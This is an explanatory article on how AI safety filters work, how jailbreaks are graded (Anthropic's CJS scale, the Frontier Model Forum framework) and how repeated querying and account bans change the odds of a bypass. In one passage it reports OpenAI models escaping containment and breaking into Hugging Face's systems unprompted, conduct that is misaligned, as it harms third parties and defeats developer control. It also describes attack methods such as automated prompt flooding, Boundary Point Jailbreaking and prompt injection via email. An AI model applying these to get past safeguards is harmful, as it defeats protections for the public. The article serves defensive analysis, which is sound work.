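# AI safety filters that can be bypassed, and why governments restrict access because of them

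## What safety filters are and how people reach a model

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came after officials learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safety filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user.

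A safety filter, or safeguard, is any measure that a developer builds into or around an AI model to stop it from giving dangerous help. The models discussed here are large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, when connected to other tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. Many of their abilities are dual use, meaning that they have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, an engineer might ask a model to find flaws in a bank's code in order to fix them, while a thief might ask for the same thing in order to steal. A developer who wants to sell to the engineer therefore leaves the ability in the model and adds filters to prevent the public from misusing it.

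### One model, two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, are an example of this arrangement. They have the same weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model responds. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone, with strong filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It lifted the cybersecurity filters for Mythos 5 and offered that model only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, in a program named Project Glasswing. Anthropic also said in its launch post that it planned a third configuration for selected biology researchers, without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity ones.

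One test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, suggests how much the filters hold back. Anthropic gave several models known crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser and asked them to build working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control of the program. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), while Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, succeeded in 8.8%. The test left out some of Firefox's defenses, so a real browser would be harder to exploit. When Fable 5's filters detect such a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Someone who got fully past the filters would therefore get the stronger model's help, rather than the weaker model's help that an ordinary user gets at most.

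Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) again describes one underlying model in two versions. Organizations can now apply for the Mythos version through verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

### The layers

Refusal training makes the model itself decline dangerous requests, including ones that differ from the examples the developer used. The model responds to the whole conversation so far, so it can decline a request because of what came earlier. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the components of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already put together.

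Anthropic also measured this layer without any classifiers running, by sending Mythos 5 single harmful requests in seven languages. It counted 97.09% of the responses as harmless. On requests that touched sensitive subjects but deserved an answer, the model refused only 0.03% of the time. These are good results, but about 3 in 100 harmful requests still got some help from a single message. People who keep trying to persuade a model can often get it to continue after it has refused, which an Anthropic spokesperson described to SecurityWeek as a longstanding limitation of nearly all large language models. Refusal training also doesn't help with anything outside the conversation, because the model has no record of what the same person asked an hour ago from another account.

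Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. Because they run separately from the model, they still work when a user has persuaded the model not to refuse. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier has two stages. First, a probe, which is a detector that works on the model's internal computations, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

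Classifiers can detect a pattern that builds over many steps. On ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to write exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns. 10a Labs, a firm that spent about 20 hours attacking classifiers of this type, likewise found that they reacted when enough parts of an operation had appeared together, and not just to risky words. Anthropic's launch post reports that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its cyber evaluations, but nobody was trying to evade them in those tests.

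What a classifier lacks is the circumstances of the request. In a later post on these safeguards Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as breaking into a company's network to test its defenses
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find
- benign use, such as debugging.

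The company intends to block the first two entirely, and it blocks a large fraction of the third. Whether a break-in test is legal depends on who runs it and who gave permission, and a user can lie about both.

Account monitoring catches some misuse that a check on a single conversation misses. The developer stores conversations and analyzes them together, across time and accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also show up only across many requests. Anthropic therefore keeps all prompts and answers on its Mythos-class models for at least 30 days, including those of business customers with whom it had previously agreed to store nothing. Automated systems search the records, and a few approved staff may read conversations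 that the systems flag.

Monitoring can catch misuse too late, since the user may already have the answers by the time a pattern emerges. It is also hard to reconcile with confidentiality, and many customers in regulated industries struggled with the storage rule. In response, Anthropic introduced a system in September 2026 that lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated analysis continues under this system, but the alerts go to the customer's staff and no Anthropic employee has to review them. In the meantime, eligible customers may use the Fable models with no storage at all. The classifiers still apply to that traffic, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page listing the models subject to these rules. Without stored conversations, though, it is hard to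 see how Anthropic could connect a suspicious request with one made a week earlier.

Developers also limit who gets an account and which version of a model they can use. Trusted access means giving a less filtered model only to users the developer has vetted. Through vetting, the developer learns who a user is and why they want access, which a classifier cannot determine from the text. Vetting does little to stop an approved user from later misusing the model, or a thief from using that user's login. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials. A developer can also sort people only by facts it has checked, which in June 2026 did not include nationality.

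### How the layers work together

Developers call this combination of imperfect safeguards "defense in depth", and an attacker must defeat all of them. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss only 1%, provided that their failures are unrelated. The failures may well be related, since a disguise that works on the model might also work on the classifier.

Anthropic does not claim that the layers stop every attack. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company says it aims to make any bypass either narrow or very expensive to produce, and relies on monitoring to detect and shut down the attacks that succeed. According to the System Card, Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The classifiers in this plan mainly delay attackers, so the monitoring that a customer gives up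 by opting out of storage is more than a backup.

Government bodies test some of these claims. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June order. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models and their safeguards, and it made partial progress against Fable 5's filters in a short period before launch. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers intelligence from foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

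### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier can mistakenly let a harmful request through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). In a common design, the classifier scores how dangerous each exchange looks and blocks everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. As long as some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, no threshold can eliminate both kinds of mistake.

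Because harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. These blocked requests form the safety margin, which the company made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against bypasses, because a user who gets only slightly past the boundary reaches requests that were unlikely to do harm.

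Anthropic said the safeguards acted in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch, and acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that they might block some benign requests at first. The rate would have varied by profession, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A biologist would have triggered the filters constantly, while someone drafting contracts might never have triggered them.

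Better classifiers can ease the trade-off because they separate harmless from harmful requests more accurately. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should catch and retrained it on new data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic's decision to allow more requests by moving the boundary and shrinking the margin around it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further drop in November, giving Anthropic's figure of about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust, but robustness is harder to measure than the number of blocks.

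### Four ways of reaching a model

How many of these layers an attacker faces depends on how he or she reaches the model.

| Way of reaching the model | What the user controls | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chat website or app | The conversation | All the layers, plus standing instructions to the model |
| Programming interface (API) | The conversation, the standing instructions and the software that sends requests | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and accounts |
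| Fine-tuning service | All of the above, plus examples for further training | Classifiers, monitoring and accounts, plus checks on the examples; refusal training only in part |
| Downloaded weights | The model itself and everything around it | Nothing that the user cannot remove |

The standing instructions in the first row, called a system prompt, are text the company places before every conversation. In the test with single harmful requests, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.94% of the time through the API without a system prompt, and 98.51% of the time with the one Anthropic planned to use on its website. The system prompt cut the share of harmful responses by about half.

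An API lets a customer's software send requests to the model directly. This makes it useful to businesses, but attackers also need it to automate thousands of attempts. Anthropic did not give API access to the outsiders it paid to attack Fable 5's safeguards, and it lists this as one reason to be cautious about the good results. When a request is blocked in the apps, a weaker model takes over and the user gets a notice. A blocked API request instead fails with a stated reason, unless the customer has arranged for another model to answer. Many businesses reach Fable through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where Anthropic applies the same policies.

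Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, which changes its behavior. Companies use it to teach a model their own style or a specialized task. When a developer offers it as a service, the customer supplies the examples, and the developer trains and runs the altered copy on its own machines. The developer can inspect the examples beforehand and keep classifiers running afterwards, but fine-tuning can weaken the refusals the model learned earlier.

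Developers do not have this control over an open-weight model, which is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The downloaded model includes its refusal training, but the user can try to train it away. Any classifier runs only if the user chooses to run it. The developer has no stored conversations to search and no account to close, and later improvements to the safeguards do not reach copies that have already been downloaded.

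Theft would put a closed model in much the same position. In its System Card, Anthropic judges that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The company does not believe such states are currently prioritizing this.

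## What counts as a bypass and how serious it is

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and Anthropic uses "bypass" to mean the same thing. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft's threat researchers define a jailbreak as any technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail, and the consequences depend on what those safeguards were meant to prevent. Tricking a homework helper into writing rude limericks and getting Fable 5 to write ransomware are both jailbreaks, but only the ransomware would worry a government.

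### Failures that people confuse with jailbreaks

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or a document. For example, an assistant that summarizes a customer's email might read a message containing hidden instructions to forward the customer's passwords. The victim here is the model's user, who in a jailbreak would be the attacker. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests the security of AI systems, measures how models respond to prompt injections.

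Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* uses the terms interchangeably, while Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* classes jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. The difference matters when officials decide who may use a model, because vetting users can keep out would-be jailbreakers but can't stop an honest user from receiving an email that contains malicious instructions for the model.

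A thief who steals an account from a company with access to Mythos 5 gets a model whose cybersecurity filters the developer has already lifted, and so may not need to trick the model. Better login security would help, but retraining a classifier would not.

A model can also exceed its instructions without anyone prompting it to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of its models with reduced safeguards when the models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. No user had bypassed a filter, so better filtering of users' requests might not have helped. Preventing this kind of failure depends more on how the developer trains and contains the model.

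Fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing is different again, because it changes the model itself and leaves the user free to ask plainly.

### Three grades of jailbreak

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far they reach into the range of requests its classifiers block. The mildest reach only the safety margin, which consists of requests that are blocked even though they are probably harmless. For example, a user might get the model to point out a software flaw that any ordinary scanner would also find. The safeguard has still failed, but the user has gained little that could hurt anyone.

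A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one harmful behavior. Anthropic considers most of these low to moderate in severity because an attack usually takes several steps. An intruder may have to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, move through the victim's network and hide the traces. If a jailbreak helps with only one of those steps, the intruder still needs skill or other tools for the rest.

A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in an area, such as cyberattacks. It is the most worrying grade of bypass because it can help with every step of an attack and the attacker does not have to start again for each new request. Anthropic said on June 30, 2026, that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

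Different testers need a numerical cutoff between narrow and universal jailbreaks to compare their results. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. With 40 test requests, it would have to succeed on at least 31. Any such cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and the result also depends on which requests the testers choose.

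AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that narrow jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk areas. Few people would call a jailbreak moderate in severity if it worked only for sabotaging power stations.

The mildest grade also depends on the developer's own settings. If one company blocks all requests to scan code for flaws and another allows the simple ones, getting a simple scan counts as a jailbreak only with the first company's model. A developer that widens its safety margin will therefore tend to have more jailbreaks to report, even if its model gives less dangerous help, so counting jailbreaks without grading them would make cautious developers look worse.

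### Hard cases

When a programmer asks a model to fix the security flaws in some code, the model has to find them first, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where they were. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a security patch, but it treats fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign because defenders constantly need this help. It aims to block the automatic writing of exploits and the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot find.

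The same request can be harmless or high-risk depending on how obscure the flaw is, and people may not know how obscure it is until the model has found it. If the model repairs a simple mistake, no safeguard has failed. If a user disguises a search for obscure flaws as a repair job and gets results that the classifier would have blocked had the user asked openly, that is a jailbreak, and its grade depends on what the model found.

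The kind of output does not determine the grade either. Anthropic places exploit writing among its high-risk uses, and the model in the Amazon report had produced exploit code once. Anthropic still graded that bypass as an intrusion into the safety margin, because every weaker model it tested could produce the same code. It had earlier described the government's evidence as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". That description fits both of the lower grades, so an official told only that a jailbreak is narrow cannot tell whether it unlocked anything harmful.

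A leaked system prompt is easier to classify. Users sometimes get a model to reveal these standing instructions. Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes its own system prompts, so under its rules a leak is not a failure. A business that built a product on the model might object if its instructions contained trade secrets. The leak would breach its confidentiality but would not bring the user any closer to carrying out an attack.

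One answer is poor evidence of how serious a bypass method is. Suppose a student gets past a chemistry filter and receives an explanation of a reaction taught in every school. A library would provide the same information, so judged by this answer alone, the bypass looks like an intrusion into the safety margin at most.

A careful tester might choose a school-level question to demonstrate a jailbreak method without producing anything dangerous. If the same method would also get the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the jailbreak is serious even though the answer was harmless. To grade its severity properly, someone has to try the method on other requests, including harmful ones, under controlled conditions.

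### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, so that developers and governments could describe the risk of a jailbreak in the same terms. Software security already has a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. 0DIN had also proposed a numerical score for jailbreaks, based on their severity, flexibility and impact.

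The CJS scale has five bands, running from CJS-0, which is merely informational, up to CJS-4, which is critical. The three between them stand for low, medium and high severity. Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below it, so a CJS-4 is much more than twice as bad as a CJS-2. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
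- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low, while one that works on the first or second try scores high.
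- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

Capability gain concerns hacking skill and ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. For example, an expert prompter might need a week to get a jailbreak working, but the model might then write attack code that few human hackers could.

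Unreliable output lowers the capability gain from a jailbreak. If the model lists 20 supposed flaws and only two are real, an attacker still needs enough expertise to identify those two, which is the expertise the jailbreak was supposed to replace.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or popular it is. Otherwise the sum gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but never lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposes a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, if the developer cannot quickly block the technique, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another.

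*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's example ratings, from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a well-known way of attacking databases, is rated CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

Anthropic plans to use the scores to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirms the severity.

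### How the same output can lose its severity

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging component. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw at different dates.

In the December 2021 version, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak gives the attacker a way into many systems whose owners do not know they need protection, so the capability gain is large and the rating is severe. In the present-day version, every scanner detects the flaw, so jailbreaking a model to find it gives an attacker no capability gain over running a scanner. The jailbreak is therefore rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

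The rating measures the severity of the jailbreak, not the software flaw itself. Attackers can still use Log4Shell against unpatched servers, but the jailbroken model no longer adds to that danger.

This example is compatible with the rule against lowering scores, which stops assessors from reducing a score they have just calculated. An assessment made years later would start from the tools available by then and could produce a lower score. A severity score therefore needs a date, because officials who act on an old one may be guarding against something that has since become commonplace.

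### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Like Anthropic's scale, it covers cyberattacks and does not rate jailbreaks in biology or chemistry. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the proposal strikingly similar to Anthropic's. It notes that Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company contributed to the framework.

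The Forum scores four axes from 0 to 3. The first two in the table below make up severity, and the other two make up likelihood.

| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
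| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or specialized infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The four scores combine into a final rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should help keep a popular but weak trick from outranking a serious method. That could happen if an assessor simply added the four scores. A popular trick that gave attackers very little might score 1 for capability gain and 3 on everything else, for a total of 10. A hard-to-find method that unlocked nearly all of a powerful model's abilities might score 3 for capability gain and 1 on everything else, for a total of 6.

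Anthropic's draft deals with part of this problem by ending the scoring when a jailbreak gives no capability gain and by letting assessors raise a score. A jailbreak with a small gain could still score higher because it is popular.

The two scales also differ on secrecy. Under Anthropic's rules, a jailbreak can score 0 for discoverability because the person who found it is keeping it confidential. Its severity rating sensibly rises if someone publishes it, but the low score is right only if nobody else finds the jailbreak independently. The Forum's lowest score depends on how much money, access or equipment it takes to find the jailbreak, which may be a better guide to whether a second person could find it.

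The Forum's top score for scope is easier to reach than FAR.AI's standard for a universal jailbreak. A method could score 3, the maximum, by working for two unrelated kinds of attack, even if it fails on most other harmful requests.

The Forum still expects companies to handle jailbreaks that score 0 through their ordinary policies and standard security ratings. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model jailbroken to flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak scores 0 unless it produces a better attack than the ones for sale. The Forum set December 21, 2026, as the deadline for comments on the framework and advised against relying on it before then.

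### Whether jailbroken models keep their abilities

The top score for capability gain raises the question of whether a jailbroken model performs as well as one without safeguards. It may perform worse, because many jailbreaks surround a request with distracting or disguised text, and having to interpret that text might make the model worse at the task. Researchers call this loss of performance the "jailbreak tax". If the tax were large, an attacker who got past the filters would still not get the model's full capabilities.

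In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the jailbreak tax at Anthropic. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked safeguards in actual use, including testers at government institutes. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology, which stood in for dangerous questions. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, since a real attacker would also look for the most effective one.

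Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The average losses in accuracy were 20.4 percentage points for Haiku and 7.1 for Opus. One reason is that weaker models often could not interpret disguised requests that stronger models could.

The most effective jailbreak, an automated method named Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced performance even less, by about 2% for Opus 4.6. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology prompts, between 92% and 100% of attempts with this method got past Anthropic's classifier, depending on the model. Versions of the attack that evaded the classifier more thoroughly did not reduce performance any further, so defenders cannot count on stronger attacks producing worse answers.

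These results bear directly on capability gain, because a jailbroken Opus 4.6 on average outperformed an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. An attacker would therefore have had better help from jailbreaking the stronger model than from using the weaker one. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaking to meaningfully reduce a model's ability when they argue that the model is safe to release. This conclusion is inconvenient for their employer, so there is less reason to suspect that they exaggerated it.

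The evidence is weaker for long, complicated tasks. Across all the models, jailbreaks lowered scores by 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that mostly required recall. The researchers call this pattern suggestive, because five tests are too few to establish it. In a preliminary experiment, they also tested a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training on a many-step task, and a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average.

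A cyberattack is more like that long task than an exam, so jailbreaking a model may still remove much of its ability to help with one. But the loss of ability on exam questions shrank as models improved, and it would be risky to assume that the loss on longer tasks will stay the same.

### From getting an answer to acting on it

A correct answer is useful to an attacker only if they can do the work it describes. This is difficult in laboratory biology, which depends on practical skills such as keeping cells alive and noticing when a culture is contaminated. In a randomized laboratory trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a series of biology tasks, some with access to AI models and some with only the internet. Few people in either group completed the whole series, and the group with AI models did not do significantly better.

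The trial gives reason not to treat a model's exam results as a measure of what its users can do. But it used models from mid-2025, so it does not show how much a 2026 model would help. It also tested novices, while Anthropic gives its highest score only to jailbreaks that produce expert-level output or greatly speed up experts. A trained biologist stuck on one step might gain more from a good answer than a beginner who struggles with every step.

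Acting on a model's answer is probably easier in cybersecurity than in a laboratory. A model connected to the right tools can write an exploit, run it, read the error message and try again, without relying on a person's manual skill. This is one reason to be careful about applying the laboratory result to the cyber jailbreaks that the two severity scales cover.

### Who does the grading

Resilient Cyber objects that a severity scale will lack credibility if the companies whose models it grades also own and maintain it. Anthropic had this conflict of interest in June, when two of its models were suspended and it had an obvious commercial reason to regard the reported bypass as minor. Moving the work to the Forum prevents any single company from controlling the scale, but the Forum's members are still developers.

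Anthropic's rule against lowering scores offers only limited protection because it applies after an assessor has scored the four axes. The most important judgment comes earlier, when the assessor decides whether there is any capability gain. If the assessor decides there is none, the process ends.

Outsiders can check many of these judgments. If a company claims that weaker models produce the same output, anyone who has the prompts can run them on those models. But publishing the prompts would spread the jailbreak, so a trusted body usually has to do the checking, such as CAISI, which tested the Fable 5 safeguards. Independent groups can also run their own tests. Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control over the findings and lets others examine the data, although it also does private evaluations for AI labs.

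Resilient Cyber would prefer to have an existing security organization manage the scale, such as OWASP, which is known for ranking software risks. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the article's author acknowledges being a founding member of that project.

Even an impartial score leaves out a lot. Resilient Cyber gives the example of CVSS, which rates how bad a software flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system is exposed. The US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores. Jailbreak scores could mislead in the same way. A technique might work equally well on a customer-service chatbot and on a model that can change a company's live systems, but the consequences would be very different.

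### The moving baseline

The other main objection concerns the tools that assessors use as a baseline for measuring capability gain. As all models improve, more dangerous abilities become ordinary, and the severity scores of jailbreaks that unlock them fall toward zero. A developer's scores could therefore improve without it strengthening any safeguards. If a careless competitor released a powerful model with weak filters, jailbreaks of other developers' models would be rated less severe even though the public had become less safe.

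The usual defense is that a severity score should measure what fixing the jailbreak would achieve. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in one model inconveniences that model's legitimate users and barely slows the attackers. FAR.AI also notes that an attacker refused by one model can move to another. On this view, the problem is the careless competitor, and giving another company's jailbreak a high score would not fix that.

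I think this defense works for a single jailbreak but not for the industry as a whole.

Suppose two companies release models that, once jailbroken, can both find the same dangerous kind of flaw. Each company gives its own jailbreak a score of zero because the other company's model can do the same. Yet attackers have an ability they would lack if both companies fixed their safeguards.

Assessors could avoid this by comparing a jailbreak only with what other models do without one. That would overstate the gain in some cases, because real attackers jailbreak other models too, and FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested. Including jailbroken competitors in the baseline reflects an attacker's options more realistically, but it also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else.

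## Bypass by repeated querying, and what it costs

How much a jailbreak matters depends partly on how much work it takes to find. The simplest way to find one is to send many versions of a request until the model answers. A program can do this automatically through an API, so a filter that stops nearly every request may still let one through eventually.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, four experts at UK AISI asked a chatbot for the ingredients needed to make anthrax, and it declined. They then used a program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The newspaper withheld the chatbot's name.

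### The arithmetic of many tries

Suppose each try has a chance *p* of getting past a filter, independent of the results of the other tries. The chance that one try fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a filter stops 99.9% of tries, the probability *p* that a try gets through is 0.001. An attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and one who makes 5,000 has about a 99% chance. A program that sends one request per second would finish 5,000 tries in less than an hour and a half.

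| Share of tries the filter stops | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 5,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

If the filter becomes ten times better, the attacker needs ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. This is an obstacle for someone typing by hand, who might give up after a hundred tries, but a much smaller one for a program, which can run for longer.

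The total number of tries also depends on whether the attacker can reuse a successful jailbreak. If each try has a probability *p* = 0.001 of working, one success takes 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who needs 20 different forbidden answers, and whose jailbreaks each yield only one answer, needs about 20,000 tries. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker searches once and can then reuse it for most of the remaining questions.

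### Why real tries are not independent

Sending a classifier the same text again usually produces the same result, so an attacker has to vary the request. Variations on one idea tend to fail together, so an attacker does better by switching between different ideas. Suppose that one disguise in ten works 1% of the time, and the other nine never work. The average chance of success per try is 0.1%, the same as before. An attacker who picks one disguise and uses it for all 1,000 tries succeeds only about 10% of the time, because nine times out of ten that disguise never works. If they pick a disguise at random for each try, their chance goes back up to 63%.

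Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. UK AISI reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) that an automated attack can succeed even when the attacker learns only whether each query was flagged.

Attempts within one conversation also affect each other, because the model responds to everything that came before. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a test of 15 models by Cisco, which sells networking and security products. For eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, results differed by more than 15 percentage points depending on the testing method. The article concludes that the single-message scores most labs publish are probably not enough.

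Developers can make later tries harder. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. An attacker whose failures attract attention may therefore face a stricter model on the next try. A developer may also find and fix the weakness while the attacker is still searching.

Some of these effects help the attacker and others help the developer, so the formula gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for an attacker's chances. But it does show why a filter's success rate on single requests is a poor guide to how well it will stop someone who keeps trying.

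### What account bans change

Now suppose that every failed try carries a 1% chance that the developer bans the account. On each try, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of success and a 0.999% chance of losing the account. The chance of succeeding before a given account is banned is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.999), or about 9%. The attacker would need about 11 accounts on average, each lasting about 91 tries.

Bans don't make the filter harder to pass, so the average number of tries is still 1,000. But they force the attacker to use more accounts, and how hard those are to get depends on what the developer asks for at registration. If it asks only for an email address, getting 11 accounts is a minor nuisance. If it checks an identity document, the attacker has to steal 11 identities or find 11 people willing to lend theirs, and each of these gives investigators a lead.

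The average number of accounts an attacker needs is roughly one plus the ratio of the chance of a ban to the chance of success. The attacker needs about 101 accounts if the developer either catches attackers ten times as readily, so that each failure carries a 10% chance of a ban, or makes the filter ten times better and leaves the chance of a ban at 1%. Better monitoring can therefore increase the number of accounts needed as much as a better filter does. Bans also widen the gap between narrow and universal jailbreaks. At the original rates, an attacker who had to search separately for each of 20 answers would use up about 200 accounts.

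These figures assume that a ban takes effect immediately. If the ban came a day later, a program would already have made all its tries. They also assume that the developer treats each account separately. If the developer notices that several accounts share payment details or send nearly identical prompts, it can close them all at once, including ones the attacker has not yet used.

UK AISI developed and ran the attack behind its February result on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and it notes that repeated flags on a standard account would probably have led to a ban. It recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many queries, because this kind of attack is difficult to stop by judging each query alone.

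Bans also harm honest users. Under the 1% rule, a security engineer whose legitimate work set off the filter 100 times would have a 63% chance of losing their account. A developer can reduce this problem by vetting such users and giving them trusted access, or by having a person review the account before closing it. But review takes time, and an attacker can keep trying in the meantime.

### How long experts need

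Outside testers generally measure a filter's strength by the effort needed to bypass it. UK AISI counts hours of expert work. With the companies' cooperation, its red team poses as attackers and looks for universal jailbreaks.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart. The team broke the first system in 10 minutes because a publicly known method still worked on it. The later system took more than seven hours, and the team had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks performed about equally well, but the second took about 40 times as much expert effort.

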